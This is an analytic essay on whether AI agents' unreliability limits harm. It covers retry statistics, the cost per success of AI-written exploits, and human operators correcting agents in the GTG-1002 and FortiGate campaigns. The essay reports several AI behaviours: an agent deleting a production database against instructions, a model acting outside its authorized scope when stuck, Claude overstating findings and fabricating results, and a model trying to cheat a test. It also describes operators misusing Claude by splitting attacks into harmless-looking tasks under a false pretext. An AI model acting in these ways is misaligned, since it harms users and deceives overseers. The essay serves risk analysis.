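# Does the unreliability of AI agents protect against harm? Retries, irreversible actions and human correction

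## How repeated attempts change an unreliable agent's chance of success

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents do work such as writing and testing software with little supervision, and they often fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents inside the company independently finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent.

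Many of the harms people fear from agents, such as a break-in to a company's network, also take many steps. If an agent fails most long tasks, does that make people safer?

An agent too unreliable for an employer may still be useful to a criminal, who may need it to succeed only once and can discard the failed attempts. For an employer, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because reliability matters a great deal in them and the results are hard to check, according to a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do (METR, 2026). The researcher does not try to identify these tasks.

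The opposing view is that unreliability only increases the number of attempts needed to cause harm. If an agent succeeds one time in three, someone can run it three times, or ten. This assumes that another attempt is always possible, that someone can tell the successful run from the failed ones, and that the agent has some chance of success.

A retry is a further attempt at a task, or at one step of it, after a failure. A random slip is a failure that varies from run to run. For example, an agent might drop a promising idea too early on one run but not on another. A systematic deficit is a missing ability that makes an agent fail the same kind of task on nearly every attempt. Retries can overcome random slips but not systematic deficits. A terminating mistake makes further attempts impossible, for instance because a network's defenders notice the intruder and shut it out. An irreversible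 action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, has effects that nobody can undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense.

### Long tasks and retries

If a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $s$, and any wrong step ruins the task, then the agent succeeds with probability $s^n$. At 95 percent per step, its chance of completing a twenty-step task is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. An agent can therefore look competent at every step and still fail most long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described a similar pattern in the agents of that time, which seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

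Now let the agent start again after each failure. If an attempt succeeds with chance $p$, it fails with chance $1-p$. All of $k$ attempts fail with chance $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with chance

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the first success comes after $1/p$ attempts on average. For the twenty-step task that means 2.8 attempts on average, and ten attempts bring the chance of at least one success to about 99 percent. Researchers write this quantity as pass@k. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat it as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do. The formula assumes that the attempts do not influence one another and that the odds stay the same throughout.

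Retries lose their power quickly as tasks get longer. With 95 percent a step throughout:

| Steps | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 99% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 8% | 55% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% | 169 |

The unreliability in the last row gives real protection as long as every failure sends the agent back to the start. If a person can see which step went wrong and have it redone, a task of a hundred steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, takes about 105 tries at individual steps instead of 169 attempts at the whole task.

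Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. It does not measure how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The latest available figure is second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that METR's November 2026 update puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week.

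Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) showed that assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work in a task fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. Under this assumption, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success.

Under that rule, a user who needs 99 percent reliability can give an agent with a forty-hour horizon tasks of up to about 35 minutes. A misuser (a person or group who deliberately uses an agent to cause harm) may accept one success in ten, and can give the same agent tasks of up to 133 hours. That is only 3.3 times the horizon, though, and each further extension of the same length takes more additional attempts than the last. A task ten times as long as the horizon takes about a thousand attempts on average, or 32 if the next model doubles the horizon.

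Forethought's essay leaves open whether the rule holds outside METR's set of mostly software tasks, and it seems not to hold inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A constant failure rate starting from there would give between 4 and 19 percent success on tasks of two to four hours, but OpenAI reported 46 percent. The comparison is rough, since Naam adjusted his number and OpenAI's is an estimate, but the gap is wide. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ so much that an agent nearly always succeeds at some and hardly ever at others. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this, with 79 percent success at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for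 the systems that serve its models.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. One, the erratic agent, has a 30 percent chance of solving each task. The other, the patchy agent, always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven. An ordinary test allows one attempt per task, so both agents score 30 percent on average.

With ten attempts per task, the erratic agent can be expected to solve $1-0.7^{10}$ of the tasks, or about 97 percent, while the patchy agent still solves only three of the ten. If a task instead requires ten correct runs in a row, the patchy agent still succeeds on the same three, while the erratic agent almost never succeeds on any. A company would therefore rather use the patchy agent and leave the other seven tasks to its staff, but the agent would be useless to a misuser who wanted one of those seven done.

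The chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is called pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed it for tasks that must be done correctly every time. According to Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, pass@k nears 100 percent by the tenth attempt, while pass^k nears zero. This is true when the agent has a middling chance of success on each attempt at a task. For the patchy agent, both measures stay at 30 percent however many times it runs.

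Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that average accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose a consistency score, the average over all tasks of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the task. The patchy agent would score 1, the maximum, and the erratic agent 0.16. They ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task of two benchmarks. All the models had low consistency by this measure, and overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Low consistency is a problem for an airline that wants an agent to handle refunds, but it should not reassure anyone worried about harm, because inconsistent agents gain most from retries.

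Real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

Failure on every attempt also does not prove that an agent lacks an ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures agents by the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which the agent can interact with its surroundings during each attempt. Some gains come only from more rounds, however many attempts the agent makes. An agent that exhausts its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one run) halfway through a task can fail all of a hundred attempts, then succeed with a larger budget.

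### Three sources of harm

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the user is trying to misuse the agent. Failed attempts use up a misuser's resources but otherwise don't matter, so the formula for the probability of at least one success describes their situation well.

An agent's failures can themselves cause harm when a careless but well-meaning user gives it a legitimate job and too much freedom. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. By the same formula, if one run in a hundred ends in a destructive mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake in a hundred runs is 63 percent. Having a person review the work before it takes effect protects the careless user, and Rabanser and colleagues credit that review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. They add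 that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable when working unsupervised.

An agent can also exceed its instructions and do harm that nobody wanted. In its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI distinguishes malicious misuse by people from unauthorized behaviour by the model.

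An agent's failure at its assigned task may trigger a harmful action. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go outside its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results come from a company's own test and are weak evidence about other situations, but they show that an agent can fail at its assigned task and still act outside it. Whether unreliability protects anyone depends on how well the agent performs the unauthorized action, which its score on the assigned task may not reveal.

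### Five questions for any particular case

How much protection an agent's failures give against a particular harm depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What does a failure cost? The price may be a few minutes of computing, or weeks of work and scarce materials. Computing is not free either: at list prices the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, which makes a thousand attempts at a long task a serious expense.

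2. Can somebody check whether an attempt succeeded? *τ-bench* ties pass@k to tasks with good verification, such as code that either passes its tests or does not. Without a check, ten attempts yield ten candidates and no way to choose among them. In its report on OpenAI's figures, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

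3. Can a person repair a single step? If so, the chance of an unbroken run matters much less. The person needs enough skill to see which step went wrong and to put it right, or at least to have the agent redo it, and not every misuser has that.

4. Can a mistake end the attempt? If the first error gets the attacker shut out for good, $k$ is 1 and the twenty-step task stays at 36 percent. Irreversible actions raise the same question from the victim's side, since one bad run is then enough.

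5. Is the failure random? This is the hardest to answer from outside, because a slip with long odds and a missing ability can produce the same row of failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the statistical reason: when no observed run succeeds, the usual estimate of pass@k is zero for every $k$, and the true chance of success may still be above zero.

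## Writing software exploits offline, where a failed attempt costs little

An exploit is code or data that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its makers did not intend, such as run an intruder's commands. Criminals and spies write exploits to break into systems, and security teams write them to prove that a flaw is dangerous. A skilled person may need days or weeks to write one, and most of what they try fails.

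These failures do the attacker little harm, because the work can be done in private. Anyone can run a copy of a common browser or operating system on their own machine, crash it, restart it and try something else without the software's owners seeing. Success is also easy to check, since a working exploit makes the copy do something it otherwise could not, and a short script can test for that. Because retrying is so easy, only a systematic deficit in the agent gives much protection.

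### Buying exploits with tokens

The security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) tested this in January 2026, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He built agents on two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and had them write exploits for a new flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his Opus 4.5 agents had found the flaw, and no public exploit existed for the models to copy. The six scenarios differed in which protections he switched on and what the exploit had to achieve. Each agent had ten runs, each with a budget of 30 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that companies charge for). With Opus 4.5, a run that used the whole budget cost about $30.

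The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour. Only the hardest scenario needed more than 30 million tokens. GPT-5.2 solved it with 50 million in a little over three hours, and that run cost about $50. But Heelan ran four agents on it in parallel, and he puts the true cost nearer $150. An attacker has to pay for all the runs because nobody knows beforehand which one will work.

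heise online's *AI and Security* praises Heelan's experiment for its published code and raw data, and notes that he checked the results strictly and caught one of the models trying to cheat. It judges that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford a thousand runs at $50 each.

Heelan expects tokens to replace skilled people as the limit on how much of this work a group can do. He names two conditions. First, the agent must be able to search for a solution without human help. This requires a suitable environment and tools, and the agent must learn enough from each attempt that extra tokens explore new possibilities. An agent with a systematic deficit would not meet this condition. Second, something must verify the solution quickly and accurately, also without a human. He calls exploit writing the ideal case and says his experiment provides less information about work inside a live network,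 where one wrong action can end the search.

QuickJS is a relatively easy target. Heelan says the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and at least ten times as complex. He thought models could probably exploit those too, now or soon, but said nobody could be sure without using the tokens to test it. The agents also got past protections only through known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do.

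Four months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on a larger target, using 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, gained full control of the engine through 21 of them. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did it on two flaws with proprietary tools. Each model had up to 300 rounds of interaction and six attempts per flaw, fewer than a determined attacker could use. Even so, the gap between 21 and none suggests that a few more attempts would not have made up for what the other models lacked.

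### When a person has to do the checking

Finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting one, and it may not meet Heelan's second condition. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of network file-sharing code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The code contained a flaw that he had already found by hand. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw in 8, reported no flaw in 66 and raised false alarms in 28. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model from Anthropic, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

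If each run has an 8 percent chance of finding the flaw, fifty runs have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one correct report. But a person still has to identify it among the wrong ones, and most of the roughly 36 reports from Heelan's 100 runs were wrong. When Heelan gave o3 more of the code, about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. Another report described a real flaw he had not known about. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

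Heelan does not say how long he took to sort the reports, but he says he could walk a colleague through the known flaw in ten minutes. If a specialist needed only that long to judge each report, checking fifty false alarms for every real flaw would take more than eight hours. He also doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough. Some of o3's reports correctly described his proposed fix for the known flaw as insufficient, but he noticed this only when he went back through them, after learning of the problem from the report on the new flaw.

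An attacker without Heelan's expertise would find it much harder to tell a real flaw from one of the model's plausible mistakes. Being wrong most of the time therefore makes the model less useful to such attackers, which gives some protection as long as nobody can automate the checking.

Replying to a reader, Heelan wrote that it would not matter if 99 percent of a model's output were nonsense, as long as there was a way to verify results. People already have a way to do this for some flaws. Many serious flaws involve a program reading or writing memory that it should not touch, and standard tools detect this while the program runs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 flaws Anthropic reported to Firefox's developers after a search with its Opus 4.6 model were real. They had no such check for flaws in a program's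 logic, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, because the program never does anything that a tool can recognise as forbidden.

### What a working exploit costs

Carlini and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know beforehand which run would find it.

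A more useful measure is the cost per success, which is total spending, including failed runs, divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per success is $c/p$. At $20 a run, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred runs costs $2,000 per success.

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.6 write exploits for the flaws it had found in Firefox. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 for each. Both worked only in a test version without some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what a hijacked part of the browser can reach.

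A month later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written a working exploit 181 times in the same kind of test, also without the sandbox, and had gained partial control another 29 times. The formal version of the test has 250 trials, according to Anthropic's safety documentation for the model, which makes the success rate about 72 percent. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred runs. Those runs were earlier and less formal, and Anthropic was testing its own products, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

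The safety documentation suggests that spending more on Opus 4.6 would only have produced more exploits of the same flaw. Opus 4.6 could exploit just one of the flaws in the test, and that one unreliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four. The older model seems to have lacked the ability to exploit the other three. If every run had the same small chance of success, another $4,000 would have bought about two more exploits, and a criminal group that needs only one way in might think that a fair price. Once Mozilla repairs the flaw, though, further spending on Opus 4.6 would probably buy nothing.

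Retries can also repeat a bad choice. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic ran the test again without them. Its smaller model Sonnet 4.6 then did better than before. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified those two flaws as the most promising but failed to exploit them, and succeeded with others only once the two were removed. If so, many retries of the original task could all have failed on the same two flaws.

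Later models have come close to the maximum score on this test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had written working exploits in 245 of the 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

Harder targets did not necessarily make exploits more expensive. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can work backwards from a published repair to the flaw it fixes, and then exploit that flaw on machines that have not yet installed the repair. Given 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, roughly what each exploit had cost with Opus 4.6 on a weakened Firefox. Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, came close to a working Windows exploit in several trials but never finished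 one.

Other tests are larger and give lower prices. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives each agent one attempt of up to two hours per flaw. In its experiments the best agent solved 157 tasks, while all the runs together solved 239, so a misuser with several models could get further than one with only the best of them. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) later ran a system of parallel agents on the test's 869 flaws, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It reports the average cost per flaw attempted, from which the total and the cost per success follow:

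| Model and target | Total cost | Working exploits | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, weakened Firefox | $4,000 | 2 | $2,000 |
| Mythos Preview, Windows kernel | $15,700 | 8 | $1,960 |
| Opus 4.7, ExploitGym | $4,200 | 12 | $349 |
| GPT-5.5, ExploitGym | $30,800 | 129 | $239 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight), ExploitGym | $18,200 | 157 | $116 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), ExploitGym | $4,200 | 79 | $53 |

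The ExploitGym rows come from a comparison meant to show the advantages of the DoGNAVY system, and the three groups of targets differ in difficulty.

Cost per success is an average over the flaws that an agent managed to exploit, which tend to be the easier ones. GLM-5.2 has the lowest cost per success in the table, but it exploited only half as many flaws as GLM-5.3. The 78 additional exploits from GLM-5.3 cost about $14,000 more, or $180 each. A misuser who needs an exploit for one particular program therefore cannot tell from the table what it would cost, and some flaws have no cost per success because the agents tested never exploited them. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cost the most to run on type-safety flaws, in which a program mistakes one kind of data for another. They cost an average of $54 and $30 a task and triggered several of the flaws, but never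 completed an exploit.

A failure to produce any exploits is hard to interpret unless a lot of money was spent trying. Heelan asks AI companies to report how many billions of tokens they spent attacking a hard target and how many exploits they got, and says zero would be fine if the spending was very large. Carlini and colleagues report something close to this for attacks on Linux over a network. Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

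They also distinguish between defences that make an attack tedious and defences that block it. They expect the first kind to weaken considerably, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at scale. Retries also make up for a defence that only lowers each attempt's chance of success.

### Who gains when outputs vary

Some writers think the variation between a model's outputs itself helps attackers. In *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, the blogger bulutmf describes it as a free search. Someone writing fraudulent emails can ask for twenty versions, discard nineteen and touch up the best. A defender using the same model to monitor a company's network has to deal with all of its mistakes, including false alarms, missed break-ins and the occasional shutdown of the wrong machine.

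*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that an attack that fails against one system may work against another, while defenders have to guard against everything and can't trust AI models in critical systems because the models make errors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a failure does an attacker little harm unless it alerts the defenders and reveals the attacker's methods. An attacker who develops an exploit offline doesn't run that risk until using it.

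An attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so variation in whether it works becomes a problem for them too. Testing it offline beforehand helps with this as well. In the V8 test described by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits had worked only some of the time.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes that attackers have the advantage. It had AI agents attack and defend in hacking contests and found that the two sides did about equally well once it accounted for the defenders' practical constraints. These were live contests between 2025 models, so the result is only weak evidence about offline work, where an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as the money lasts.

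The better reply is that defenders can practise too. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers (tools that bombard a program with random inputs until it crashes) first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence. The same could happen with models. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and fixed most of the reported problems in the next release. Ben Asher and colleagues estimated at the time that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it. That favours defenders, who can repair a flaw without writing an exploit.

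How much a defender gains by searching first depends on how many runs it makes. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each run has a 1 percent chance of finding any one of them. The defender makes 100 runs and repairs the flaws it finds, and then an attacker makes 100 runs with the same model. Each flaw has a 37 percent chance of escaping the defender, and the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding a flaw that escapes. Across 20 flaws, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one that the defender missed. If the defender makes 300 runs and the attacker still makes 100, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls to 47 percent. If the defender makes 1,000 runs, it falls below 0.1 percent. At the OpenBSD price, 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000.

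A browser maker can easily afford that, but volunteers who maintain a small program may not be able to. The calculation also assumes that repairs are instant. Anthropic checks its reports by hand before sending them out, and when Carlini and colleagues published their account, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Attackers do not have to wait for repairs to reach users. Xiao and colleagues found that the model could turn a published Firefox repair into a working exploit in under an hour, which was 18 days before the repaired browser reached users. Updates often take much longer to reach medical devices and industrial control systems.

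The calculation also assumes that both sides have the same model. Whoever first gets a better model can find flaws that no current model can. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview partly to give defenders that head start. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to become widely available within six to twelve months. Mythos Preview could then exploit 157 of the flaws in ExploitGym. By November the DoGNAVY system had exploited the same number with an open-weight model, although it ran several agents in parallel and matched Mythos Preview on only this one test.

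## Human operators who repair an agent's mistakes

An agent can work on an exploit for days unsupervised because a script can test the result on a private copy of the program. Few other parts of a break-in have such a test, so someone has to judge whether a password the agent reports is real, whether a stolen file is valuable and where in the network to go next. A person can make these judgments while the agent does most of the work. Human correction means that a person checks an agent's work and repairs or replaces the steps that went wrong. A person who knows enough to do this can make good use of an agent that would almost never finish a long task alone.

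### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for running Claude models as agents. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

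The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

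In its announcement of the report, Anthropic says people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

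Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made results up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to validate everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company does not say how long this validation took. An experienced intruder can easily catch both kinds of mistake by trying the password or searching the web for the supposed discovery. A flaw or a valuable database that Claude overlooked would be much harder to notice.

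Outsiders can do little to check this account. Anthropic names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. It also sees only what the group did with Claude, so if the operators planned, checked or hacked with other tools, the AI's real share was lower than the estimate. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace and volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but an agent can make thousands of requests while a person does the few hard tasks. The day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The division of labour it describes is plausible, but the percentage is a rough estimate.

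### How much work repair saves

When every mistake sends the agent back to the start, a task of $n$ steps, each with a chance $s$ of success, takes $1/s^n$ runs on average. Most of these runs are short, because each one stops at its first mistake, and the average length is $(1-s^n)/(1-s)$ steps. Multiplying the two gives the average number of tries at single steps:

$$\frac{1/s^n-1}{1-s}.$$

If a person catches each mistake as it happens and the agent redoes only that step, the agent needs $n/s$ step attempts on average, where $n$ is the number of steps and $s$ is the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds. For 50 steps at 90 percent, that is about 56 attempts, compared with about 1,930 if the agent must start the task again after each mistake.

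The operator does not have to look at every step. Suppose that they review the work after each block of steps and have the whole block redone if it contains a mistake. The agent does not notice its own mistakes, so it always works on to the end of the block. For the same 50-step task the averages are:

| Steps between reviews | Reviews by the operator | Steps carried out by the agent |
|---|---|---|
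| 1 | 56 | 56 |
| 5 | 17 | 85 |
| 10 | 14 | 143 |
| 25 | 28 | 696 |
| 50 | 194 | 9,700 |

Reviewing every ten steps takes the fewest reviews, and the agent's extra work costs little. If the agent gets 98 percent of steps right rather than 90 percent, the operator can review only after the whole task is finished, and will need fewer than three reviews on average. A modest gain in reliability can therefore remove most of the human work.

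The table assumes that the operator spots every mistake. Suppose instead that the operator checks each step but notices only a share $c$ of the mistakes, and that a missed mistake ruins the task. Each step is then eventually done correctly with probability $s/(1-(1-s)c)$. With nobody checking, the agent completes the 50-step task 0.5 percent of the time. This rises to 7 percent if the operator notices half of the mistakes, 33 percent if they notice 80 percent, and 76 percent if they notice 95 percent. An operator who misses one mistake in five therefore still fails at most tasks of this length, even with unlimited retries.

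### The FortiGate campaign

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a much less skilled operator. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. These firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker's tools scanned the internet for firewalls whose management page was reachable from outside, then tried commonly reused passwords. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited flaws in the devices.

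The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce commands. AWS could follow this closely because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They could not compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed or improvise when the standard approach did not work. Their notes record repeated failures where victims had already patched the flaw or closed the necessary port, or where the flaw did not exist in the victim's version of the operating system. The notes on one victim describe its most important systems as "well-protected". In another case the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step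 plan to reach the systems that their existing tools could not.

When the defences were good, the attacker moved on to easier targets, which is also a way of retrying. Further attempts against a well-defended network may be useless, because the attacker lacks the same ability each time. But if an attack works against one organisation in a hundred and always fails against the rest, an attacker who tries a thousand organisations can expect ten break-ins. Someone who will accept any victim can therefore profit from an agent that fails against nearly all of them.

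AWS does not say how many organisations the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown, but the harm was serious. The attacker broke into the systems that several organisations use to manage staff accounts, copied complete databases of login credentials and went after backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack. The attacker's lack of skill protected organisations with good defences but did little to protect the rest.

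GTG-1002 had chosen its roughly 30 targets, and a spy who wants one ministry's files gains nothing from breaking into a badly defended shop. Such a group needs operators who can solve the problems that come up at its chosen targets. But comparing the two campaigns cannot show how much the operators' skill mattered, because the campaigns also used different AI tools and faced different defences.

### Measuring how much help an agent needs

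In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate an agent's chance of success at tasks it almost never completes alone. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) explain and test both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as though it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates of all the stages.

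The expert best-of-N method measures human help directly. At each step the model produces N possible outputs, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert chooses the highest-ranked output that would make progress. Choosing the $i$-th output counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The top output counts as 1 bit and the sixteenth as about 8. (Picking one of 16 equally likely outputs would ordinarily count as $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits.) If the expert gives $b$ bits in total, the method estimates the agent's chance of succeeding without help as $2^{-b}$.

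An expert can also repair an agent's mistakes by choosing among its outputs, which can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 20 percent of the time. Alone, it completes the task about once in ten million attempts. If it produces 16 independent outputs at each step, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is right, and an expert who always recognises the right one completes the task 75 percent of the time. The expert only chooses among outputs, so this fails at any step where none of them is right.

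Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with 100 ordinary runs on each of ten small tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When success was judged by the agent's final answer alone, the milestone method gave an upper limit below the true success rate on seven of the ten tasks, because agents often reached the answer without passing the prescribed stages in order.

The expert method did worse. In one task the agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on through eight stages. The agent succeeded in 96 percent of runs, but the method estimated 0.4 percent. That is about $1/2^8$, because the method counts at least one bit for each of the eight trivial steps. On another task the agent gave the right final answer 91 percent of the time, but the estimate was 0.2 percent.

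Both methods therefore make agents look safer than they are. Højmark and colleagues call the expert method unreliable for decisions about safety. The models they tested are long out of date, but the fault is in the formula, so it would affect newer models too.

Evaluators have since turned to other kinds of test. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs agents through whole simulated attacks at set computing budgets, as in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Other evaluators give people the same tasks with and without AI, which measures the person and the agent together.

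Evaluators still test agents from prepared stages, and recent work shows how much the results depend on whether a person can preserve the agent's progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) returns to one of DeepMind's 2024 tests, a four-stage task on which two early Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at every stage. Those failures may not rule out success for someone who can try many more times.

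If every failure sends the agent back to the start, forty failures are enough to conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts at single stages. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, the same forty failures support that conclusion for only 10 attempts, at the same confidence level. The limits differ because, while the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk when failures erase everything, but multiplies it by $2^4=16$ when the agent keeps its progress through four stages. An operator can therefore put the agent in the riskier position just by saving its work after each stage, without contributing any skill.

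Even the figure of 10 attempts assumes that no stage is easier in real use than it was in the test, whatever happened before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption, but the test does not check it. An expert who completes a stage by hand breaks the assumption.

### Who can supply a missing ability

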